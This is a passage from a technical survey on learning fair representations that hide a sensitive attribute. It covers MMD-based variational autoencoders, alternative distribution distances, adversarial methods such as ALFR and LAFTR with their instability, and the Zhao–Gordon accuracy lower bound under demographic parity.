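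The printed formula divides by γ, while the Gaussian kernel above multiplies by it, so the two match only at γ = 1. Botros and Tomczak (2018), in *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder*, used the printed formula with γ set to twice the number of latent dimensions. This is a sensible choice. With 50 dimensions, two random draws from the prior have an average squared distance of 100, which gives a similarity of around e⁻¹. The Gaussian kernel with γ = 1 would give around e⁻¹⁰⁰, too small to be useful for training.

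The penalty compares randomly drawn codes, and Louizos and colleagues also used drawn codes for prediction because the extra noise helped hide S. As with LFR's prototypes, an owner should draw each person's code only once, because averaging many draws would reveal the mean the encoder computed. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) also uses a variational autoencoder with an MMD penalty, but applies the penalty to the means and uses them as its codes.

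### How well the VFAE removed S

Louizos and colleagues trained a linear logistic regression and a random forest to recover S from the finished codes. A random forest combines many decision trees and can find non-linear patterns. They ran the same tests on their version of LFR.

On Adult, the random forest recovered S from LFR's codes despite their small parity gap. An owner who had checked only the gap, or run only a linear test, could have released those codes believing S was gone. The VFAE removed S most thoroughly while keeping most of the information about the label. The MMD penalty also considerably reduced the VFAE's parity gap, measured on both yes-or-no predictions and average probabilities.

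On Health, both classifiers could recover S from the codes of the model without the MMD penalty. With the penalty, only the random forest did better than chance, so some information about S remained. LFR gave the same result. Accuracy on Health is uninformative because every model seemed to predict "no hospital stay" for everyone.

Botros and Tomczak later measured the effect of the penalty on the same data splits. All figures are percentages, and the gap is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities:

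| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Gap | Recovery of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, no penalty | 82.0 | 5.4 | 66.1 |
| Adult, MMD penalty | 81.3 | 2.5 | 67.4 |
| Adult, majority guess | 75.0 | – | 67.0 |
| German Credit, no penalty | 72.4 | 2.7 | 80.1 |
| German Credit, MMD penalty | 72.7 | 0.6 | 80.1 |
| German Credit, majority guess | 71.1 | – | 80.1 |

On Adult, the penalty more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Recovery of S, which Botros and Tomczak tested only with logistic regression, was close to the majority rate with or without the penalty. A code can still contain information about S when recovery is this low. Suppose two thirds of people are men, and some region of the code contains 30% of the men and 50% of the women. Men are still the majority in that region, so "man" remains the best guess for everyone and recovery stays at 67%. But a vendor who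 accepted only people in that region would produce a parity gap of 0.2. A classifier trained with the two groups weighted equally would guess "woman" in that region and "man" elsewhere. It would be right for 50% of the women and 70% of the men, an average of 60%, compared with 50% for a constant guess.

The penalty also requires S to be known for enough people. When Botros and Tomczak hid S for 95% of the training data, the gap on Adult with the MMD penalty was 8.1 points. They also gave prediction more weight in that experiment, so the missing S values may not explain the whole increase.

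The text of the VFAE paper probably swaps the sensitive attributes for Adult and German Credit, which complicates comparison with the 2013 results of Zemel and colleagues. It gives age as S for Adult and gender for German Credit, the reverse of the 2013 experiments, but its plot of the Adult codes shows men and women. Botros and Tomczak also use gender for Adult and age for German Credit.

The plot uses t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two in a way that tends to keep neighbours together. With both the shared prior and the MMD penalty, men and women are practically indistinguishable in the plot. This is weak evidence that S is gone, because t-SNE can miss separation between groups. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) trained a model on handwritten digits and found that some classes separated cleanly along a single direction even though a t-SNE plot did not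 show it.

### When removing S improves predictions

Louizos and colleagues also tested the VFAE on Extended Yale B, a set of face photographs of 38 people. The task was to identify the person, and S was the direction of the light, with five possible values. Accuracy at predicting the light's direction fell from about 96% on the original images to about 50% on the codes (44% with a random forest and 57% with logistic regression). Accuracy at identifying the person rose from 78% to about 85%. If the five directions were equally common, guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the codes still held a lot of information about the lighting.

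In another test, the model learned to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative using labels from one type of product, such as books, and then classified reviews of another type, such as electronics. S was the product type. Across 12 pairs, the VFAE was more accurate than a leading adversarial method on nine and close to it on the other three. Logistic regression recovered S better than the random forest on every pair and on the faces, but the random forest did better on Adult, so an owner should try several kinds of classifier when checking for S.

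Removing the lighting helps because lighting has nothing to do with who is in the photograph. A classifier trained on a limited number of images can mistake a shadow for part of someone's face, and removing the lighting prevents this error. But in the Adult dataset, gender is correlated with the income label. Some features that predict income also predict gender, so matching the groups' codes removes information the classifier could have used.

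Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, give a condition under which requiring parity does not reduce accuracy. If the probability of a positive label, given a person's features, has the same distribution in both groups, then at least one of the most accurate classifiers satisfies parity. Equal base rates are not enough, since in one of their examples half of each group has a positive label, but the most accurate classifier accepts 20% of one group and 80% of the other.

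Parity can improve accuracy when the recorded labels are biased. In another of their examples, a person's true chance of success is 0.7 or 0.3, depending only on a feature that is equally common in both groups. The recorded labels follow those chances in one group, but in the other group everyone has a 0.4 chance of being recorded as a success. The best classifier for the recorded labels rejects everyone in the second group, and its error rate is 0.35 on those labels and 0.40 on the true outcomes. Requiring parity lowers the error on the true outcomes to 0.30 but raises the error on the recorded labels to 0.40, so an owner who saw only the recorded labels would conclude that parity had reduced accuracy.

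### Other ways to measure the distance

Later researchers still used a matching penalty but measured the distance between groups differently. The table shows several distances for the earlier example, in which the first group's codes are all 0. In the last column, the second group's codes are ±3 instead of ±1.

| Distance | Second group at ±1 | Second group at ±3 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0 | 0 |
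| Squared MMD, γ = 1 | 0.77 | 1.50 |
| Optimal transport, squared distance | 1 | 9 |
| Sigmoid integral probability metric | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, γ = 1 | 1.33 | 17.3 |
| Total variation | 1 | 1 |

#### Sinkhorn divergence

Optimal transport measures the least effort needed to move one group's codes onto the other's. Unlike the squared MMD, which levels off at 1.5 in this example, it keeps growing as the groups move apart, so training still has a clear direction in which to improve. The Sinkhorn divergence makes transport easier to compute by adding a smoothing term of strength ε, and then corrects for the smoothed cost of moving each group onto itself:

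$$S_\varepsilon(P_0, P_1) = OT_\varepsilon(P_0, P_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}OT_\varepsilon(P_0, P_0) - \tfrac{1}{2}OT_\varepsilon(P_1, P_1)$$

*Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* (2018) showed that the Sinkhorn divergence, which lies between optimal transport and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is never negative and can scale to large datasets.

Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting MMD and Sinkhorn Divergences for Fair and Transferable Representation Learning*, trained an encoder on many related tasks, fixed it, and then trained a linear predictor for a new task. The tasks were predicting exam scores at London schools, exam grades at the University of Genoa, and film ratings. S was gender. Each cell below gives the error rate on the new task, followed by the parity gap, for encoders that did not receive S:

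| Dataset | No penalty | Means only | MMD | Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | 7.7%, 0.088 | 9.9%, 0.018 | 10.1%, 0.017 | 10.2%, 0.017 |
| University | 9.1%, 0.175 | 11.7%, 0.136 | 11.9%, 0.126 | 11.6%, 0.115 |
| Films | 7.9%, 0.128 | 10.3%, 0.012 | 10.1%, 0.009 | 9.8%, 0.008 |

Sinkhorn was slightly better than MMD on two datasets, but matching the means alone achieved most of the reduction in the gap. The predictors were linear, so equal average codes were enough to give equal average scores, as with LFR. The experiment therefore could not show the main advantage of matching whole distributions, which is protection against vendors who use non-linear predictors.

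Oneto and colleagues also proved that a small MMD on the training tasks will probably carry over to new tasks if there are many more training tasks than dimensions in the latent code. They did not extend the proof to Sinkhorn. In the published NeurIPS 2020 reviews of the paper, one reviewer noted that no theorem covers accuracy on new tasks and questioned whether the adversarial methods used for comparison were strong enough. MMD also has a computational advantage. Rychener and colleagues showed how to estimate the gradient of a squared MMD penalty from small batches without systematic error, which makes training on large datasets practical.

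#### The sigmoid integral probability metric

An integral probability metric is the largest difference between two groups' averages that any function in a chosen family can produce. *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a very small family, in which each function takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the code and passes it through an S-shaped curve. Finding the function that produces the largest difference is like training an adversary with a single neuron, so this method is close to the adversarial approach.

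Kim and colleagues proved that the metric is zero only if the distributions are identical. When it is small but not zero, the difference in average scores for a broad class of smooth predictors is at most a constant times the metric's cube root. A metric of 0.001 gives a limit of 0.1 times that constant. For a narrower class of very smooth predictors, the limit is proportional to the metric itself. Neither result covers a vendor who applies a sharp cut-off. In the example, the metric is only 0.5, but a vendor who accepted only the codes near 0 would create a parity gap of 1.

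The method took less compute to train than the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, and its training was more stable. On ACSIncome, with codes learned without income labels, it reduced the parity gap from 0.135 to 0.017, while accuracy fell from 71.6% to 69.5%. The adversarial method had almost the same accuracy and a gap of 0.027.

#### MMD-B-Fair

In *MMD-B-Fair*, Deka and Sutherland (2022) minimise the power of a statistical test, the probability that it detects a real difference between the groups. When they penalised a normalised MMD directly, the penalty outweighed the classification objective, and the codes became perfectly fair but useless for prediction. Power is easier to balance against other goals because it always lies between 0 and 1.

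Calculating the test's threshold is the expensive part. The usual method shuffles the group labels many times, which takes perhaps a hundred times as many matrix operations as the MMD itself. It also rarely let training reduce the power below about 0.5. Deka and Sutherland instead use the formula for a test that splits the data into b blocks of B people and averages their results:

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{b}\,\frac{\text{MMD}^2}{\sqrt{V_B}} - t_\alpha\right)$$

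Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, V_B is the variance of the estimate from one block, and t_α is a fixed threshold. They also use several kernel widths at once, so that the encoder cannot retain information about S at a scale that one kernel would miss.

Neural networks trained to recover S from these codes did no better than guessing the majority group. But an MMD test with a learned kernel, applied to 64 samples at a time, was much more sensitive to the remaining differences. The Adult results call for caution because S and the label were strongly related in the training data but independent in the test data, so parity reduces accuracy much less than it normally would.

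Deka and Sutherland then trained codes to predict the Charlson Index on Heritage Health and used them to predict five other medical conditions. For metabolic conditions, their method had a parity gap of 17.9 points when it matched groups separately for each label and 34.4 when it matched them overall. The sigmoid metric had a gap of 45.5. In Kim and colleagues' own experiment on the same task, the sigmoid metric's gap was only 8.4, but they trained their codes without labels, and the gap was just 9.3 even with no fairness penalty. A penalty's results with one way of training the codes can therefore be a poor guide to its results with another.

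#### The Cauchy–Schwarz regularizer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, combine the three averages from the MMD formula differently, adding the logarithms of the two within-group similarities and subtracting twice the logarithm of the between-group similarity. The resulting measure keeps growing as groups move apart, and it corrects for differences in scale. It takes about as much computation as MMD, and that amount grows with the square of the batch size.

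On Adult with gender as S, Liu and colleagues report:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.5 |
| MMD | 81.9% | 2.5 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 |
| Mutual information | 81.8% | 0.7 |

The MMD penalty also roughly doubled the gap in equal opportunity, while the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty reduced it by 73%. But MMD was applied to the latent codes and Cauchy–Schwarz only to the final predictions, so another vendor could still use S if it remained in the codes. Some of the 1.4-point difference in accuracy may therefore come from protecting the codes rather than from a weakness of MMD as a distance.

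## Matching by training against an adversary: from ALFR to LAFTR

An MMD penalty requires choosing a kernel before training, and a poorly chosen width can miss a difference between the groups' codes. An adversary avoids that choice. It is a classifier that learns to predict S from the codes while the encoder is still changing them, so if the encoder removes one clue to S, the adversary can learn another. Edwards and Storkey introduced this approach to fairness in 2015 with Adversarial Learned Fair Representations (ALFR). They took it from domain adaptation, where researchers had used an adversary to make data from two domains indistinguishable. In 2018, Madras and colleagues introduced Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations (LAFTR), which changed the adversary's score. They proved that the best possible score limits how unfair any downstream classifier can be.

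### The game between four networks

ALFR trains four neural networks together: an encoder, a decoder, a predictor of Y, and an adversary that estimates the probability a(Z) that S = 1. The joint loss is

$$L = \alpha C + \beta D + \gamma E$$

C is the squared reconstruction error and E is the predictor's log loss. D is the adversary's log loss with its sign reversed:

$$D = \mathbb{E}\big[S \log a(Z) + (1-S)\log(1-a(Z))\big]$$

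With two groups of equal size, D is about −0.69 if the adversary can only guess, and it rises towards 0 as the adversary becomes more accurate. Training adjusts the adversary to make L as large as possible and the other three networks to make it as small as possible:

$$\min_{\text{encoder, decoder, predictor}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\; L$$

The other two terms stop the encoder from simply giving everybody the same code.

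Ideally, the program would find the best adversary for the current encoder before updating the encoder. Edwards and Storkey considered this unrealistic, so their program alternates, updating the adversary on one batch of people and the other three networks on the next. (The paper's pseudo-code assigns each update to the wrong set of parameters, presumably by mistake.) The solution of the game is a fixed point of this process, but training is not guaranteed to reach it.

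The main difficulty is keeping the adversary accurate enough to be useful, but not too accurate. The encoder learns from the gradient of the adversary's log loss, which is proportional to a(Z) − S. If the adversary assigns a probability of 0.99 to S = 1 for someone whose S is 1, this factor has a size of 0.01, 50 times smaller than for a prediction of 0.5. A very accurate adversary therefore gives the encoder almost no signal, even though the code reveals S. A poor adversary produces large gradients, but they come from a rule that has little to do with S, so following them does little to remove information about S.

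Edwards and Storkey also tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above an upper threshold, such as 90%, and pausing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below a lower threshold, such as 60%. This sometimes helped. The lower threshold would rarely matter on Adult, however, because an adversary that always guesses "man" scores 67%.

### Half the H-divergence

Edwards and Storkey related the game to the parity gap using the H-divergence. Take a class H of yes-or-no classifiers that includes the opposite of each of its members. The H-divergence is twice the largest difference in positive rates that any of them can produce between the groups:

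$$d_H(Z_0, Z_1) = 2 \max_{\eta \in H} \big|\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(Z_0)] - \mathbb{E}[\eta(Z_1)]\,\big|$$

The parity gap of any classifier in H is then at most half the H-divergence, which is the largest gap within the class. If H contains every possible classifier, half the H-divergence is the total variation distance, which was 0.2 for the earlier three-value code. If H contains only linear classifiers, the bound does not cover a vendor who uses a random forest.

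The bound in the paper applies only to the sample. Extending it to the population requires an allowance for sampling error, which is larger for more flexible classes of classifier. ALFR also trains the adversary on log loss and uses the result in place of the maximum, which it never computes.

### ALFR against LFR

Edwards and Storkey compared ALFR with LFR on Adult and on the hospital records, a dataset they called Diabetes. They scored each model by its accuracy minus t times its parity gap. On Diabetes, the task was to predict whether a patient would be readmitted, and S was whether the patient was Caucasian.

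On both datasets, ALFR had the higher score at every value of t tested. The difference was statistically significant for most values on Adult, and for values up to about 2 on Diabetes. These tests used only five data splits, and the paper gives the results as graphs, without exact figures. LFR often got stuck during training, so some of ALFR's advantage may come from being easier to optimise. Increasing the weight on D relative to E reduced the parity gap roughly linearly up to a point, after which it had little effect.

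The fairness results cover only the parity gap of ALFR's own predictor, a logistic regression on the codes. They give good evidence that ALFR can train a fair classifier but only weak evidence that its codes are safe to release to a vendor.

### LAFTR's score for the adversary

Log loss averages over everyone, so the larger group dominates it. LAFTR instead averages within each group first. If h is the adversary's guess at S, its score is

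$$L_{adv}(h) = P(h=0 \mid S=0) + P(h=1 \mid S=1) - 1$$

This is the share of the first group that the adversary identifies correctly, plus the corresponding share for the second group, minus 1. Any constant guess scores 0 and a perfect adversary scores 1, whatever the group sizes.

Madras and colleagues illustrate the difference with a code that is either 0 or 1. In their example, 95% of people have S = 0, and the code is 1 for about 3% of people with S = 0 and 40% of people with S = 1. A vendor who accepts only people whose code is 1 produces a parity gap of 0.368. An adversary trained on log loss estimates the probability that S = 1 as 3% when the code is 0 and 40% when it is 1. Both estimates are below one half, so the adversary predicts S = 0 for everyone and appears to have found no difference. With LAFTR's score, the best adversary predicts S = 1 whenever the code is 1 and scores 0.368,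 which equals the parity gap.

The example overstates the problem a little. The adversary's two probabilities still differ, and its log loss is 0.167, compared with 0.199 for an adversary that cannot see the code. Training an encoder to raise that loss would therefore push it somewhat towards removing the difference. But the owner cannot use the log loss to determine how large a parity gap a vendor could create, as they can with LAFTR's best score.

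The proof is short. Take any classifier g and suppose it accepts people with S = 0 more often. Let the adversary guess the opposite of g, so that h = 1 − g. It then guesses S = 0 for everyone g accepts and S = 1 for everyone g refuses. Its score is

$$P(g=1 \mid S=0) + P(g=0 \mid S=1) - 1 = P(g=1 \mid S=0) - P(g=1 \mid S=1) = \Delta_{DP}(g)$$

If g favours the other group, the adversary copies g instead and gets the same score. The best adversary scores at least as well, so its score is at least the parity gap of g. Since g could be any classifier, the best adversary's score is an upper bound on every classifier's parity gap.

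In the earlier three-value code, the best guess at S was right for 80% of the first group and 40% of the second. The best adversary therefore scores 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, which equals the largest parity gap a vendor could produce.

### Giving the adversary the label

For equalized odds, the adversary receives the true label Y as well as the code. LAFTR computes the same score separately for people with Y = 0 and people with Y = 1, then adds the two. The proof is the same, except that the adversary chooses for each label whether to copy g or guess its opposite. For equal opportunity, LAFTR uses only one of the two scores.

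The earlier loan example shows why the label matters. The bank approved 50 people in each group of 100, although 60 in the first group and 40 in the second would have repaid. Suppose the code is simply the bank's decision. Without the label, the adversary sees half of each group at each value and scores 0. With the label, it can use two differences:

- Among people who would repay, the bank approved 50 of 60 in the first group and all 40 in the second. The adversary guesses the first group for anyone refused and the second for anyone approved, and scores 1/6 + 1 − 1 = 1/6.
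- Among people who would default, the bank approved nobody in the first group and 10 of 60 in the second. The same rule scores 1 + 1/6 − 1 = 1/6.

The total is a third, which is the equalized odds gap of the bank's decisions.

The adversaries in these proofs use only the classifier's predictions. Madras and colleagues point out that training against such an adversary would have the same effect as adding the classifier's gap to its loss. This protects against one classifier but does not limit what a vendor could do with the codes, so LAFTR's adversary takes the codes as input.

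### Results on Adult and Health

On Adult, Madras and colleagues trained LAFTR separately for parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity, each with a range of adversary weights. They then fixed the encoder and trained new classifiers on its codes without a fairness penalty. When the gap on a criterion had to be small, the version trained for that criterion tended to be the most accurate. On parity, LAFTR's score also did better than ALFR's log loss. They attributed the less consistent results at larger gaps to unstable training.

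The Health experiment tested codes on tasks that the encoder had not seen. Madras and colleagues trained the encoder with reconstruction loss and an equalized odds adversary, using the Charlson Index as the label and age over 70 as S. They then trained classifiers to predict whether a patient had made an insurance claim for each of ten common groups of conditions. The averages below come from their results for the individual conditions, and the last column shows how often a new network recovered S from the codes:

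| Source of the codes | Average equalized odds gap | Tasks on which it was fairest | Recovery of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original features) | 0.261 | 0 | – |
| Ordinary network | 0.244 | 1 | 78.7% |
| Network with a fairness penalty on its predictions | 0.232 | 1 | 78.4% |
| Adversary that sees only predictions | 0.249 | 1 | about 78.7% |
| LAFTR | 0.158 | 7 | 76.1% |

The codes trained to give one fair classifier were hardly fairer on new tasks than codes from an ordinary network. LAFTR reduced the gap by about 40% compared with the original features, although the paper's text reports an average improvement of about 20%. It was only slightly less accurate than the other methods.

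Large gaps remained on some tasks, including 0.439 for metabolic conditions. These gaps are consistent with the proof, even for a perfect adversary, because the equalized odds bound applies only to the label the adversary received. That label was the Charlson Index, and the new tasks had different labels. The parity bound does not involve a label, so it applies to any task. An owner who doesn't know the vendor's task can therefore promise parity in principle, but not equalized odds.

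S was recovered with an accuracy close to the 74% that comes from always guessing the larger group. A low MMD does not guarantee that S is hard to recover. When the adversary saw only predictions and the encoder included a reconstruction loss, the MMD between the groups was 0.000034, almost as low as LAFTR's 0.000027, yet S was still recovered with 78.7% accuracy.

### The target and the adversary's data

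The owner has to choose a fairness criterion before training. Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, compared three versions of LAFTR on Adult with their own method, L-MIFR:

| Method and target | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAFTR, parity | 0.029 | 0.244 | 0.027 |
| LAFTR, equalized odds | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
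| LAFTR, equal opportunity | 0.098 | 0.154 | 0.022 |
| L-MIFR, all three | 0.057 | 0.123 | 0.026 |

The encoder trained for parity had an accuracy of 0.821 and the smallest parity gap, but its equalized odds gap was more than three times as large as that of the encoder trained for equalized odds. Judged by its parity gap alone, the parity-trained encoder would seem very fair, but someone who cared about mistakes would prefer a different one. The loan example showed the same conflict between the two criteria.

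With L-MIFR, the owner sets a limit on each kind of leakage instead of a fixed penalty weight, and the program raises a weight whenever the codes exceed the corresponding limit. This also saves computation. In one experiment, Song and colleagues needed one run for each set of limits, whereas a search over fixed weights took 25 runs.

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, found that the owner can also change the criterion by changing the adversary's training data. They replaced ALFR's alternating updates with a gradient reversal layer. In the forward pass, the layer gives the adversary the code unchanged. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by −λ, so a single update trains the adversary to predict S and the encoder to hide it.

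If the adversary is trained on people with both labels, the encoder has to hide S across the whole population, which leads towards parity. Training it only on high earners means the encoder has to hide S only among them, which leads towards equal opportunity for that label. The results on Adult were broadly consistent with this. Data from high earners did most to equalise the rate at which the model correctly classified high earners, and data from low earners did most to equalise the rate for low earners. Without an adversary, accuracy was 0.823 and the parity gap was 0.191.

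An adversary trained on equal numbers of men and women also had a much stronger effect than one trained on the natural two-to-one mix. Results varied less between runs, but accuracy fell further. Knowing S for only 500 people, or 1.5% of the training data, was enough to reduce the gaps noticeably. This is useful for an owner who cannot ask everyone for their race or gender, and the encoder doesn't need S for new people.

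However, balancing the data on both gender and income could hide a parity gap from the adversary. If the adversary sees equal numbers of high-earning men, low-earning men, high-earning women and low-earning women, a code that copies the income label carries no information about gender in that data. In the full dataset, about 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners, so the same code would allow a parity gap of about 0.2. (The paper gives the women's share as 16.5%, but this conflicts with its statement that women make up 15% of high earners.) An owner who wants parity should therefore balance the groups but keep each group's mix of labels.

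### A Wasserstein critic

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, replaced the classifier with a critic, which gives each code a score instead of guessing S. Training adjusts the critic to maximize the difference between the groups' average scores. If the critic can be any function whose output changes no faster than its input, the largest difference is the Wasserstein distance, a form of optimal transport. Unlike log loss, this distance still gives the encoder a useful gradient when the groups are easy to tell apart.

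The method comes with a guarantee. If a vendor's score ψ changes by at most K for each unit of distance between codes, then

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(Z_0)] - \mathbb{E}[\psi(Z_1)]\,\big| \le K \cdot W(Z_0, Z_1)$$

where W is the Wasserstein distance. The condition on K excludes sharp cut-offs. If everyone in one group has the code 0 and everyone in the other has 0.01, the distance is only 0.01, but a vendor who accepts codes above 0.005 produces a parity gap of 1.

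In the experiments, the critic was also linear. The difference between a linear critic's average outputs for the two groups depends only on the difference between their mean codes, so this version matched only the means. It would have measured a distance of 0 in the earlier example, where one group's codes were all 0 and the other's were half −1 and half +1, although the true Wasserstein distance is 1.

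Feng and colleagues then tested the codes with logistic regression. When its scores vary little, they are nearly a linear function of the codes, so the test was unlikely to reveal what the critic had missed. On Adult, with race as S, the highest average score for any racial group was 1.70 times the lowest with the original features and 1.01 times with the new codes. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.64 to 0.42, a large drop for a method that, in this form, mainly equalised averages.

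### Why training is unstable, and what researchers have tried

*Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* leaves ALFR and LAFTR out of its detailed comparison, citing their unstable results. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, demonstrated the problem on an artificial dataset with a known perfect solution. Each person has two features. One group forms two clusters around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), the other around (−3, −3) and (3, −3), and the label is 1 if the two features have the same sign. Reversing both signs for everyone in the second group makes the groups identical, and the first feature then predicts the label almost perfectly. Balunović and colleagues ran adversarial training 100 times from different random starting points, and it rarely found a code that hid S.

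Knobbout (2022), in *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*, traces the instability to the gradients described earlier. The encoder makes its largest changes when the adversary knows least, and its smallest when the adversary knows most. Knobbout's remedy, dampening, measures how far the adversary's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the larger group:

$$\delta = \frac{\max(0,\; \text{accuracy} - \text{majority share})}{1 - \text{majority share}}$$

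If the larger group is 60% of the data and the adversary is 80% accurate, δ is 0.5. A small δ gives the adversary little influence on the encoder until the adversary improves, while a large δ slows the adversary's training so that the encoder can adjust. Stacking then freezes the trained encoder, adds a new one on top and repeats the training, in the hope that each round removes more of S.

Knobbout tested this on numerical descriptions of 25,000 film reviews, where S was whether the review was positive. Newly trained networks recovered S with 81% accuracy from codes trained without an adversary. With ALFR, accuracy averaged 69% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Three rounds of dampening and stacking reduced the average to 53%, where guessing would give 50%, and the standard deviation to 3 points. ALFR also did slightly better when trained against a logistic regression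 than against a neural network, probably because the simpler adversary learned fast enough to give useful gradients.

Dampening has a weakness when the groups differ in size. In the example from Madras and colleagues, 95% of people are in one group, and an adversary trained on log loss does no better than always guessing that group. δ is therefore 0 and the encoder gets no signal, although a vendor could still create a gap of 0.368.

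Researchers have tried several other remedies:

- **More than one adversary.** *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) warns that the encoder and adversary can go round in circles however large the adversary is. Its method trains several adversaries at once and restarts each at random from time to time. One experiment used ten, each with a one-in-three chance of restarting.
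- **Maximum entropy.** ALFR's encoder gains most when the adversary is confidently wrong, but anyone could then recover S by reversing its guesses. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) instead trains the encoder to make the adversary uncertain. *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (2019) credits this change with significantly better results in practice.
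- **An exact adversary.** *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021) uses a kernel regression as the adversary. A formula gives its best fit directly, so it never falls behind the encoder, but it is the best only among kernel regressions.
- **A gradual start.** *Adversarial Fair Multi-View Clustering* (2025) raises the strength of the gradient reversal layer slowly, so that the encoder learns something useful before it has to hide S.

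### Adversaries in 2025 and 2026

Adversaries remain common despite these problems. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes gradient reversal as the foundational strategy for removing attributes such as accent or gender from speech representations. *Stride-Net* (2026) uses it in a system for diagnosing disease from chest X-rays. *TabChange* (2026) removes an attribute from a person's code with an adversary, then gives the decoder a different value to work out how the rest of the record should change. In biology, *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) uses an adversary to suppress information about attributes such as tissue type while predicting the age of mice from gene activity. LAFTR itself is still in use, and *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026)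 includes versions trained on law-school data among its test cases.

Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, refined the maximum entropy approach. They train the encoder most strongly to make the adversary confuse similar values of S, such as the identities of two people with similar faces. They report 85% accuracy on Adult with 62% recovery of S, and 80% accuracy on German Credit with 70% recovery. Both recovery figures are below the 67% and 80% that come from always guessing the larger group. They treat lower recovery as better, but if they measured plain accuracy, a rate below that floor means the test classifier was poor and is not evidence that the code reveals less.

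Other researchers have tried to avoid using an adversary. Sahyouni, Vowels and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations*, call adversarial training unstable and demanding to tune. Their loss rewards a classifier for being accurate and equally accurate across groups. At one setting on Adult, it reduced the equalized odds gap by 44% and the parity gap by 19% compared with ALFR, the next best method on both measures. But equal accuracy does not hide S, and at their recommended settings a new random forest could still predict gender with a balanced accuracy of roughly 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

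### The best adversary and the one at hand

LAFTR's proof assumes the best possible adversary, but training may produce a weaker one. Suppose the adversary for the three-value code has learned only to separate the second value from the other two. Because 30% of each group has that value, the adversary scores 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0. The encoder would have nothing left to correct, and the owner might conclude that the code was safe, but a vendor who accepted only people with the third value would still produce a parity gap of 0.2.

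Any real adversary's score is therefore a lower limit on the total variation distance, while the owner needs an upper limit. This is Balunović and colleagues' main theoretical objection to adversarial training. Song and colleagues express the shortfall as an extra term in their bound on leakage, equal to the divergence between the true probabilities of S given the code and the adversary's estimates. The owner can't calculate that term without knowing the true probabilities, and an owner who knew them wouldn't need an adversary.

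The shortfall could easily be large. LAFTR's adversary had one hidden layer, with 8 units for Adult and 20 for Health, and a vendor could use a bigger network. Even a network of the same size may be enough, since Feng and colleagues found that a new classifier with the adversary's architecture could usually separate the groups after ALFR or LAFTR had finished training.

Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, object that defining removal as an adversary's failure makes the definition depend on which adversary the owner chose. Their alternative converts codes into random features, similar to those in the VFAE's penalty, then estimates the directions that separate the groups and removes those directions. This eliminates the adversarial game and its instability. But the method still defines removal relative to a family of functions that the owner selects in advance, so a vendor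 who uses a function outside that family may still recover S.

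## Why equal outcomes cost accuracy when base rates differ: Zhao and Gordon's lower bound

If codes contain no information about S, every classifier that uses only those codes has a parity gap of zero. Zhao and Gordon proved that the two groups' error rates under such a classifier must add up to at least the difference between their base rates, so the classifier must make some errors whenever the base rates differ. The result holds for any classifier that satisfies demographic parity, so it applies whether the codes were made with prototypes, a kernel or an adversary.

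### The proof in three steps

The two groups have base rates b₀ and b₁. The classifier accepts a share r₀ of group 0 and r₁ of group 1, and its error rates on the two groups are e₀ and e₁.

1. A classifier that accepts the wrong number of people must make mistakes. If 60% of a group would repay and the bank approves 50%, it wrongly refuses at least 10% of the group. The difference between a group's base rate and its acceptance rate is therefore never larger than its error rate, so |b₀ − r₀| ≤ e₀ and |b₁ − r₁| ≤ e₁.
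2. Under demographic parity, both groups have the same acceptance rate, r.
3. The distance from b₀ to b₁ cannot exceed the distance from b₀ to r plus the distance from r to b₁. Therefore

$$|b_0 - b_1| \le |b_0 - r| + |r - b_1| \le e_0 + e_1$$

The right-hand side is the joint error. In the earlier loan example, the base rates were 0.6 and 0.4, so parity requires a joint error of at least 0.2. The bank that approved 50 people in each group had an error rate of 0.1 in both, so its joint error was the minimum. It could instead approve 60 in each group, which would put all the errors in the second group, or 40 in each, which would put them all in the first. Under parity, at least one group must have an error rate of 0.1 or more.

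In a longer 2022 version of the paper, Zhao and Gordon started from the most accurate classifier for each group and constructed a randomized classifier that satisfies parity with the lowest possible error. They also extended the bound to more than two groups, where computing it requires solving a linear program.

*Costs and Benefits of Wasserstein Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) extends the bound to predictions of a quantity such as income. The simplest case follows from the same three steps. If one group earns $50,000 on average and the other $40,000, and the predictions have the same average in both groups, the two groups' average errors must add up to at least $10,000.

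### When the groups match only approximately

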